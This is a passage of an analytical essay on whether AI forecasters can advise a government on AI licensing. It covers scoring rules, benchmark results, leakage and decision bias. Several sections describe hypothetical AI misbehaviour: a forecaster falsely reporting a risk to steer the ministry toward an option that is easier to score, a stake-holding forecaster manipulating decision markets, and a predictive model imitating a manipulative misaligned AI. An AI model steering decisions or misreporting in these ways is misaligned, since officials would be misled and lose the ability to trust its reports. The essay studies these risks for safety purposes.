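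The system inside the scaffold is also less restricted than its single-number output suggests, because it searches the web, launches subagents and writes explanations. Hindustan Times calls those explanations useful for persuading decision-makers, which gives a ministry that distrusts the system a reason to discard them and keep only the probability.

### What the Brier score rewards

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while 0.7 and 0.9 both have 0.17. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, as long as the forecast does not influence the event.

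Calibration on its own is a much weaker test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question about each man's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred of those forecasts comes true, but the forecasts give no information about who will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everybody else. These forecasts are far more useful but look badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two forecasters correctly, but the gap is small: 0.0085 for the better-informed one and 0.0099 for the other.

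Average Brier scores can undervalue the ability to predict rare events, which is a problem for anybody who wants warnings. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting the correct base rate gives an expected score of 0.25 on coin flips but only 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on 50 questions of each type. One predicts every rare event perfectly but gives only the base rate for coin flips, and averages about 0.125. The other improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 but gives only the base rate for rare events, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster would rank higher on the benchmark, although a government worried about a catastrophe might well prefer the first.

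### Results against the best human forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the main public benchmark, on which the best language models then trailed superforecasters. The benchmark asks only about events that have not yet happened. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from templates applied to data series, such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had closed. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the market questions, which no system had done before.

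The test of equal accuracy with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test found no statistically significant difference, but this does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

The human baseline is old and small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. Cassi's system answered different questions in a different year, so the institute has to adjust both scores for difficulty. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated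 their forecasts, though they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

In each tournament, Metaculus combines fresh forecasts from ten professionals, whom it calls Pros, and compares the result with the combined forecast of the ten best bots, which can't see the Pros' numbers. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

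| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, based on 99 questions about events between January and May, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the Pros ahead by only 0.26 points (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still did better than individual bots, with nine of the ten Pros beating every bot in the spring and four of the ten doing so in the summer.

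A bot also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and that it beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total. The newspaper does not give the number of questions, and it notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those startups, compares tournament results like these to exhibition matches.

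The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus tournaments are the better evidence because their human forecasts are new and the bots could not read them.

### What can inflate a score

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often backtest, which means asking the system about past events while trying to limit it to information available at the time. Paleka and colleagues found that the outcomes leak in several ways. Sometimes a question's inclusion in the test gives away the answer. A test run in 2025 could include the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" only if the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one benchmark they checked, at least 10% of the questions were trivial in this way. Search results leaked later information too. A search for "jan 6" limited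 to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, an association that became strong only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

A model's training data can also include the events it is asked to forecast, even if they happened after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues changed this to November 2023 in its instructions, it gave the correct date of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that month, although they say it might have guessed. Instructing a model to ignore later events does not solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably identify which of their information is too recent. More recent training data can also help a model when no outcome leaks. FutureSearch says that Claude Opus 5 may have done better-targeted research in its backtest because the model's training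 data ran closer to the test dates.

Earlier claims of parity with human forecasters relied on backtests. In 2024 one group reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its system against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, and that another researcher could not reproduce the result on different questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported stronger evidence, with a score of 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Its live test covered only 64 questions, too few to tell whether its accuracy differed from the market's.

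Accuracy scores also depend on the choice of questions. In the 2024 edition of ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, and most of those asked, in nearly the same words, whether violence in some region would increase. A system that handles one such template well gets credit for it hundreds of times. Other questions are easy or unimportant. Dominus found that the price was already within 0.05 of 0 or 1 for half of the market questions, and *AIA Forecaster* criticizes the inclusion of questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings.

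Contests also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose every question depends on an election with two equally likely winners, and each event asked about has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 throughout and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win answers 0.9 throughout, and scores 0.09 if that is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but with enough entrants, somebody will bet on the correct side and finish first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to choosing answers this way. They do not know whether AI forecasters do it. Anybody who picks an adviser because it came first should check how it did in several separate periods.

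#### Copying the market

For market questions, ForecastBench shows each entrant the market's price ten days before forecasts are due, so a system could simply repeat that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying the market price given in the prompt. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √score), where the score is a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets about 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.93, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after Dominus corrected for running 527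 tests. This comparison is slightly harsh on the entrants because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is more recent than the price they saw.

The benchmark's own baseline models, which have no news search, typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Almost all of their apparent skill came from the price in the prompt, and they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed about right. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every forecaster the price and measuring only how much each one improves on it.

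This matters for the ministry's licensing rule because a question about one developer's plans under a rule that does not exist yet will rarely have a market price. Metaculus's tournaments give more reason for confidence here because the bots could not use the Pros' forecasts, although they could still look up public markets on related subjects.

### Questions that take years to resolve

The questions in these tests can be settled easily and soon. Metaculus's typical examples are Tesla's deliveries in one quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that its clients mostly want a spread of possible outcomes with reasons. A LessWrong essay, *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public*, argues that valuable questions tend to be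 hard and that answering them is more like a research project than a few hours of forecasting.

Accuracy also varies with the subject and the wording. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on events that happened after their training and found that adding news improved forecasts in some domains and worsened them in others. The models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events, and sometimes strayed from the question's definitions. A system's average accuracy over thousands of questions is weak evidence of how it will do on one unusual question about AI policy.

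Questions that take years to resolve also provide very little feedback. If a forecaster says 5% for events that happen 10% of the time, a standard statistical test needs about 180 independent questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error. Daily questions can provide that many in a season, but there will not be 180 decisions on the scale of AI licensing in a century, and each one may take a decade to resolve. Some forecasts will never be scored, because nobody can observe the outcome or because the question was too vague.

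Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found few lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too imprecise to judge. The evidence that exists about longer horizons concerns human forecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the two groups had done equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions only one useful study of forecasts over 25 years, which also tested people.

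There is one small piece of evidence about how accurate AI systems are two years ahead. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used a language model to combine experts' economic forecasts from a European Central Bank survey. For one year ahead, the result beat a simple average of the experts' forecasts, most clearly on economic growth. For two years ahead, the advantage shrank and was often no longer statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of the experts' two-year forecasts. The study measures how well a model combines other people's forecasts, not how well it makes its own.

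Skill at short-term forecasting may even make long-term forecasts worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) argues that good short-term forecasters learn that things change more slowly than one expects, which could be a bad rule over ten years. Metaculus includes that rule in its bots' prompt. Similarly, a developer who recalibrates a model by fitting a and b on questions that resolve within four months has no particular reason to expect the same correction to work for forecasts about 2035. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anybody to test that rigorously.

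Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment of removing everything a model knows about recent decades and then asking it to predict them. This long-horizon backtest would have to prevent every kind of leakage at once, and a model trained only on older text would probably be weaker than the one the ministry wants to consult.

#### Forecasting AI itself

The most worrying part of the record for an adviser on AI policy is that, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of its examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical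 Olympiad by 2025, which they did that July. Forecasters also underestimated progress in AI forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Cassi's system passed them on market questions in the summer of 2026. The institute's simple extrapolation of the trend had pointed to overall parity in November 2026.

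Some experts don't think the missed forecasts between 2022 and 2026 reveal a special problem. A forecaster who says 95% should be wrong one time in twenty, and because AI capabilities tend to advance together, the misses may amount to one large error instead of dozens of small ones. They think progress over the next few years could just as easily fall short of forecasts. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size and training and its performance.

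A few years of data cannot settle the disagreement. The Metaculus prompt also tells bots to give extra weight to the status quo, so AI forecasters may well make the same error as humans. That would matter to the ministry, because a forecaster that expects slow progress will make a delay in licensing look less harmful than it is. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts whether prompting a system to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress would fix this. They replied that the system then raises its numbers on every question about AI without working out what those views imply.

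### Checking forecasts that have no outcome yet

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known, because the rules of probability require forecasts to be consistent with each other. If a system gives a 25% chance that a developer will move its training abroad by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance that it will do so by the end of 2028, at least one number is wrong, since any move by the end of 2027 also counts as a move by the end of 2028. The chance that two events both happen cannot exceed the chance of either one. The chances that a bill passes and that it fails must add up to 100%.

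This kind of inconsistency always makes a system less accurate than it could have been. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.6 both to "the bill passes this year" and to "the bill does not pass this year". One of the two will happen, so its two Brier scores, where lower is better, will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it had assigned 0.5 to both, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whether or not the bill passed. A ministry can therefore catch the mistake on the day it asks, even if the question takes ten years to resolve.

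Another such test is to ask the same question in different words. If the answers differ a lot, the wording affected the forecast. A further test is to watch how forecasts change over time. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so revisions on many separate questions should not all go in the same direction. This test needs many questions because a forecast for an event with a deadline will normally fall a little each week that the event does not happen. If forecasts of AI milestones keep moving earlier, as Astral Codex Ten's list of misses suggests they might, the forecaster has probably been biased, and people can find this out before the final milestone arrives.

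In 2025 Paleka and colleagues described language-model forecasters as not very consistent, citing earlier tests by some of the same researchers. By August 2026 *Telling the Future* found that AI agents understood that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes applied probability incorrectly.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than failing them. The forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% was perfectly consistent. Code in the scaffold can also guarantee consistency by asking the model only for the probability that the bill will pass and subtracting it from 1 to get the probability that it won't, but this adds no knowledge about the parliament. A forecaster that placed every AI milestone five years too late and never revised its dates could pass every check.

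## Can forecasts tell a decision-maker which option to choose?

Suppose the ministry asks a forecaster how likely a serious AI incident is with and without the licensing rule. Comparing the two probabilities can lead to the wrong choice even if both are accurate. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an incident given that a government adopts the rule for the usual reasons. An interventional forecast gives the probability if someone imposes the rule regardless of those reasons. The ministry needs interventional forecasts, but a forecaster that learns from what happened to governments with and without such rules will learn conditional ones.

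### How a good rule can look dangerous

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 governments, half face a high danger from AI and half a low one. Without the rule, the probability of a serious incident is 0.6 where the danger is high and 0.1 where it is low. The rule halves both probabilities. Governments can partly see the danger they face, so 90% of those in high danger adopt the rule and only 10% of the others do.

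Of the 1,000 governments with the rule, 900 face high danger and 270 of those have an incident, while 100 face low danger and 5 of those have one, for a total of 275 incidents (27.5%). Of the 1,000 without the rule, 100 face high danger and 60 of those have an incident, while 900 face low danger and 90 of those have one, for a total of 150 (15%). A forecaster who gave 27.5% for governments with the rule and 15% for those without it would be perfectly calibrated, but a minister who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the rule nearly doubles the risk. If all 2,000 governments adopted the rule, they would have 350 incidents (17.5%), and if none did, they would have 700 (35%).

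Medical researchers also face this problem. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk only a little, if at all.

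### Betting on decisions

The longest debate about this problem concerns betting markets. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that governments use betting markets to choose policies expected to raise it. Traders bet on future welfare in two markets for each proposal. One market refunds all bets if the government rejects the proposal, and the other refunds them if the government adopts it. The proposal becomes law if the prices clearly show that traders expect higher welfare with it than without it.

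Dynomight objects that these prices are conditional forecasts. Traders might expect a lower Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk, even if they think his replacement would do slightly better. A falling share price might lead the board to fire him, or the firing might reveal that the board's chair hates him and will harm the company in other ways. Earlier work had made the same point, including *Prediction Markets are Confounded* in 2015, and Hanson had called the problem "decision selection bias" in the slides of *Conditional Markets*.

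Bolton Bailey tested the objection with real bidders, as Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Bailey set up markets on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Bailey would reveal which kind B was a day before the markets closed, flip whichever coin had the higher price, and refund the bets on the other. Bidders pushed B's price far above A's, although everybody knew that A was more likely to land heads, because they would win if B turned out to be the heads coin and get their money back if it was the tails coin.

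Hanson accepts the result but thinks the flaw is minor. The bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then decides. The prices were right by the time Bailey's markets closed. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would open a market just before each possible moment and include waiting as an option. Waiting is the best choice in the coin example. Somebody who waits for the reveal, then flips B if B always lands heads and A otherwise, gets heads 83.6% of the time.

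*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that the bias survives even if the market makes the decision itself. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that such a wasteful project would be approved only in a strong economy, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy and pay more for welfare bets that count only if the bull gets built. The market then approves the bull, although building it makes everybody slightly poorer. The belief sustains itself, like the startup founder's forecasts. The essay concedes that the effect shrinks when traders already know the state of the economy well, but that is when a market is least needed.

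The field evidence is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if Ford tested it. Traders were far too optimistic about features that traded at low and middling prices, perhaps because they took the decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. But Ford may also have refunded bets on some features that customers never saw, so traders may not have feared losing money on them.

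A ministry with a single AI forecaster avoids part of this problem. If it commits to following only the forecaster's numbers, no other trader's knowledge can influence the decision, so the choice reveals no information that the forecaster didn't already have. But few ministries would make that commitment, and it gives the forecaster a new incentive to misreport its forecasts.

### What the repairs cost

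#### Telling the forecaster what the ministry knows

Suppose governments adopt the rule exactly when their security service reports high danger, and the service is right 90% of the time. This produces the adoption rates in the example. A forecaster who has read the service's report can give useful numbers.

| What the forecaster is asked | Risk with the rule | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast, report unseen | 27.5% | 15% |
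| Interventional forecast, report unseen | 17.5% | 35% |
| Either forecast, after a report of high danger | 27.5% | 55% |
| Either forecast, after a report of low danger | 7.5% | 15% |

The 27.5% and 15% figures were accurate, but comparing them was misleading because they applied to governments that had read opposite reports. A forecaster that knows which report the ministry has will predict that the rule halves the risk, whichever report it is.

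This repair requires the ministry to disclose everything that will influence its choice, including secrets and political motives, to a system it does not fully trust. Political motives matter because a government that refused the rule despite an alarming report might be close to the AI industry and might neglect other precautions too, so a conditional forecast for "no rule" would include the effects of that neglect. The forecast also goes out of date if news arrives later, so the ministry should ask again just before deciding.

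#### Asking for the interventional forecast directly

The easiest fix is to ask what would happen if the government imposed the rule regardless of its reasons. A language model can understand that question and may know enough about how such rules work to answer it, but the answer is hard to check. The correct interventional forecasts are 17.5% and 35%, but the ministry would find rates of 27.5% and 15% among real governments. The forecasts would look badly calibrated, and their expected Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.04 worse than those of forecasts that matched the observed rates. A developer who keeps whichever version of a forecaster has the best record would therefore discard the one that answered the ministry's question correctly.

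Developers could test interventional forecasts against what happened after past decisions that were close to random, such as bills passed or defeated by a single vote. Few such cases exist for a subject as new as AI licensing.

#### Leaving some decisions to chance

Randomising decisions would solve the checking problem and deal with the incentive to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, illustrates that incentive with a manager choosing between two developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert believes that A's real chance is 70%. If the expert says so honestly, the manager still hires B, the improved forecast for A is never scored, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for correcting A's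 forecast.

A lone AI forecaster that optimised its Brier score would have a similar incentive. Suppose the ministry will choose between the licensing rule, with a 17.5% risk of an incident, and a crash programme to build the most powerful AI first, with a 95% risk. If the forecaster reports both risks honestly, the ministry chooses the rule, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.144. If it reports 95% for the programme and falsely reports 99% for the rule, the ministry launches the programme, and the expected score improves to 0.0475, because a near-certain disaster is easier to forecast. The false report about the rule doesn't hurt the forecaster's score, because nobody finds out what the rule would have done.

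Chen and colleagues prove that scoring can make an honest report score better than any other only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their method divides each score by the probability of choosing the option it concerns. If the ministry picked the disfavoured option one time in twenty, it would multiply the score in those cases by 20. The forecaster could no longer gain by steering the choice, and its lie about the rule would add about 0.66 to its expected total. The proof covers experts who think only about their current report and have no stake in the decision.

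*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a use in which this method does little harm. Traders bet on whether scientific results would hold up if somebody repeated the study. The organisers then repeat a random selection, perhaps 5%, and scale up the payoffs for those. Repeating an unpromising study harms nobody. In the licensing example, however, the ministry would have to launch, one time in twenty, a programme with a 95% risk of an incident, which no minister could defend. Lowering the chance of launch to one in a thousand would multiply the scores from those rare launches by a thousand, so a single unlucky result could outweigh everything else the forecaster had learned. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero.

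In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a gentler version in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it was going to make, which is less harmful than making changes it did not want. The licensing example shows that the forecast would then have to be about the random rejections specifically. If 50 of the 1,000 adopting governments cancel the rule at random, 55% of them can expect an incident, against 27.5% of those that keep it. That is the right comparison for governments inclined to adopt. But a forecast for all governments without the rule mixes these 50 with the 1,000 that never wanted it, and rises only from 15% to 16.9%, still below 27.5%. Deciding 5% of all cases by coin toss does little better. About 42% of governments would have to toss a coin before the rule looked safer in the ordinary conditional forecasts.

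A forecaster with a stake in the decision can exploit the fact that forecasts are rarely scored. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a firm, Pork, Inc., competing for a government contract. Bets pay out only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin flip, but officials choose the option with the higher price in 80% of the other cases. Pork can bid up its own price and lose money on those bets only 0.5% of the time, so it could profitably risk about 160 times the value of the contract. An AI forecaster whose goals were affected by licensing would be in the same position. Scaling up the rare scores, as Chen and colleagues require, removes most of this advantage, but a strong enough interest in the outcome could still outweigh the score.

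*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) also analyses a method that does not require the decision-maker to choose at random. The decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an option and designs the payment so that the expert earns the most by recommending the best option for the decision-maker. This works for a broad class of preferences and is sensible for human consultants. But training an AI adviser this way would reward it for the consequences of its advice, which would give it the kind of goal that restricted advisers are supposed to lack.

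### Options, questions and values

Suppose the ministry gets the right numbers, a 17.5% risk of a serious incident with the rule and 35% without it. To choose, it must still weigh the reduction in risk against the rule's drawbacks. If licensing delays useful products by six months, the rule is worthwhile only if preventing a serious incident is worth more than about 34 months of such delay (6 ÷ 0.175). A forecaster can estimate the length of the delay but not how much delay the ministry should accept to prevent an incident.

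The ministry also has to think of the options. If a minister thinks preventing an incident is worth 60 months of delay, licensing has a net value of 4.5 months (0.175 × 60 − 6) and beats doing nothing. Now suppose a simple register of large training runs would delay products by one month and reduce the risk by a third, from 35% to 23.3%. Its net value is 6 months, so it beats licensing. Even with perfect forecasts about licensing, the ministry would choose the worse policy if nobody had asked about a register.

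Small differences in a question's wording can have the same effect. If "a serious incident" means one inside the country, a rule that drives a developer abroad will look safer than it is. Hanson proposes that elected representatives define the measure of welfare in advance, starting from something like national income and adding health, leisure or the environment. This at least makes the value judgements visible to voters. But a ministry would have to agree on the measure before it knew which policy would score best on it, and some consequences of AI policy would take decades to show up in it.

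An AI system could suggest options and draft questions, but then it would no longer be only a forecaster. Even people who build forecasting bots still do substantial work preparing questions and checking answers. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of these builders, describes the human work that remains in research, reasoning and evaluation.

### Asking for a wise panel's report

The ministry could try to get the missing parts by asking a model to predict the report that a panel of wise, independent experts would publish after studying AI licensing for a year. The report would list options, define its terms and discuss the tradeoffs. The ministry would then have something close to full strategic advice from a system that, in principle, only predicts text, which is what language models first learn to do.

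One problem is that the panel never did its research. A real panel would spend its year finding out whether the danger was high or low, whereas the model can only predict what the panel might have found. If it assigns equal probability to high and low danger, half of its reports will describe evidence of high danger and half evidence of low danger, all in the same confident tone. A minister who reads a single report will mistake an invented finding for a real one. A hundred reports would show her an even split, but she already knew that the danger was uncertain. The reports' arguments and lists of options are more useful, because she can judge those for herself.

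The request can also bring back the problem with conditional forecasts. If governments mostly commission such panels when they are alarmed, a report's existence is evidence of danger. At the adoption rates in the licensing example, nine out of ten predicted panels would find high danger, although only half of governments face it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, warns that a predictive model may imitate a misaligned AI. Some of the world's text comes from AI systems, so the model may predict that a misaligned AI is the most likely author of the text it has to continue. It would then write what that AI would write, including any manipulation. This could happen even if the model had no goals of its own, because it would be accurately predicting an author that did.

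Asking for better advice makes this more likely because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, users who want more from the predicted text have to condition on something less probable. Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to the panel's report having been written by a misaligned AI that can write at any level. Suppose also that human panels produce a competent report half the time and a brilliant one once in a thousand attempts. If the ministry asks for a competent report, the probability that the AI wrote it rises only to about 2%. If it asks for a brilliant one, the probability rises to about 91%, because human panels so rarely write one.

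These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the starting probability. Hubinger and colleagues think that asking a predictive model for a good outcome can be much better than merely hoping for one, as long as the model assigns a probability substantially below 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing. The ministry may have no reliable way to find out what probability the model assigns. It could ask for a report dated before capable AI systems existed, but that panel would know nothing about current AI. It could ask for a report of ordinary competence, but a real human panel could provide that. A predicted human panel could also give bad advice, since the model might accurately predict one with a hidden interest or a bad idea.

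### Do people do better with AI forecasts?

The value of a forecast depends partly on what people do with it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gave 991 participants six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's model had instructions based on the methods of superforecasters, while another's had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

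Both groups with the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question produced extreme results, and without it the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data, and with six questions a single outlier has a large effect. The result is encouraging for a ministry that fears honest errors, because people gained even from an assistant told to reason badly. However, the experiment does not separate the value of the advice from the value of talking to a more capable model, since the control group had neither. It also shows little about how people would cope with an adviser that had its own goals, because the biased assistant was careless in general and was not told to push users towards a particular conclusion.

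Newer studies disagree about who benefits. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that less skilled forecasters gained more. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), which compared people's forecasts with a real-money prediction market, concludes that the person's abilities matter more than the model's test scores. It is a pilot with several very small groups and presents its findings as hypotheses for a larger trial. It also cites studies in which people with access to a capable model did worse than the model alone. This matters more now that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best people, because a minister who adjusts a good forecast to fit her own impressions may make it worse.

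Advice that helps each person can also hurt the group. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but could damage the combined judgement of a crowd, because a crowd's average is accurate only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose 50 officials each have an error variance (average squared error) of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1. Their average has an error variance of about 0.12. If a shared adviser cuts each official's variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance of the average rises to about 0.43. Schoenegger and colleagues did not find this effect consistently, but their participants could each steer their own conversation with the assistant. Officials who all receive the same number from the same forecaster would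 probably make more similar mistakes.

Most of these trials measure forecasts and end before anybody acts on them. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* also describes a trial in which a bakery business acted on AI forecasts of the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw away less food, but it also sold less, possibly because staff baked close to the forecast. If a roll costs 25 cents to make and sells for a dollar, a missed sale costs the bakery 75 cents in profit and a wasted roll costs it only 25 cents, so it should bake more rolls than it expects to sell. An accurate forecast of demand does not include that adjustment, so somebody who knows the cost and price has to make it.

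## Can a predictor be trained to have no goals?

A language model that writes a wise panel's report is predicting what some author would write, and that author may be dishonest. Bengio and LawZero designed Scientist AI to predict whether statements are true instead. The ministry would enter a statement such as "this developer will move its training abroad within a year of the licensing rule", and a component called the Predictor would return the probability that it is true. Today's AI forecasters also give probabilities, but they run on language models that developers have already trained to win approval and rewards. LawZero wants to train the Predictor to have no preference between outcomes. No account of a trained Scientist AI has turned up, so the case for it consists of arguments, which its designers have revised considerably since 2025.

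### How the design developed

Bengio and colleagues published the first full version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). It had two parts. A world model would generate theories of cause and effect that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Both would follow Bayes' rule, which weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how plausible it was beforehand. The resulting weights are called the Bayesian posterior. Simpler theories count as more plausible beforehand. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and it must give the data about a thousand times more probability to end up with equal weight.

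The system would average over all the plausible theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about AI incidents equally well, but one implies a 2% chance of a serious incident and the other 40%. The system would report the average, 21%. Ordinary training can produce a model that settles on either theory, because both fit the data, and a model that settled on the first would confidently report 2%.

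Bengio and colleagues also expected this approach to need less real-world data. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can practise on games generated from the rules. The inference machine could likewise practise on questions generated from the world model's theories. They acknowledged that such methods had worked mostly where the rules are known in advance, as in games, and less well where a system must learn them.

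The 2025 argument for safety was that every question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the starting weight assigned to each possible explanation. A system that had learned its task perfectly would always give that probability, so it could not slant its answers. But exact Bayesian inference is intractable because it requires summing over an exponentially large number of explanations. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors could still be biased in a harmful direction.

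In the overview of March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues discuss the danger that a network acquires goals partway through training. They argue that a network with random settings has no goals at the start, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices that will not arise by chance. The perfectly disinterested scientist at the end of training has none either. The formal paper of June 2026, revised in July, is an attempt to put an upper limit on the probability that the network acquires goals in between.

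The formal paper renames the overview's "estimator" of probabilities the Predictor and its "generator" of hypotheses the Explainer.

### Following one question through the system

#### Recording who said what

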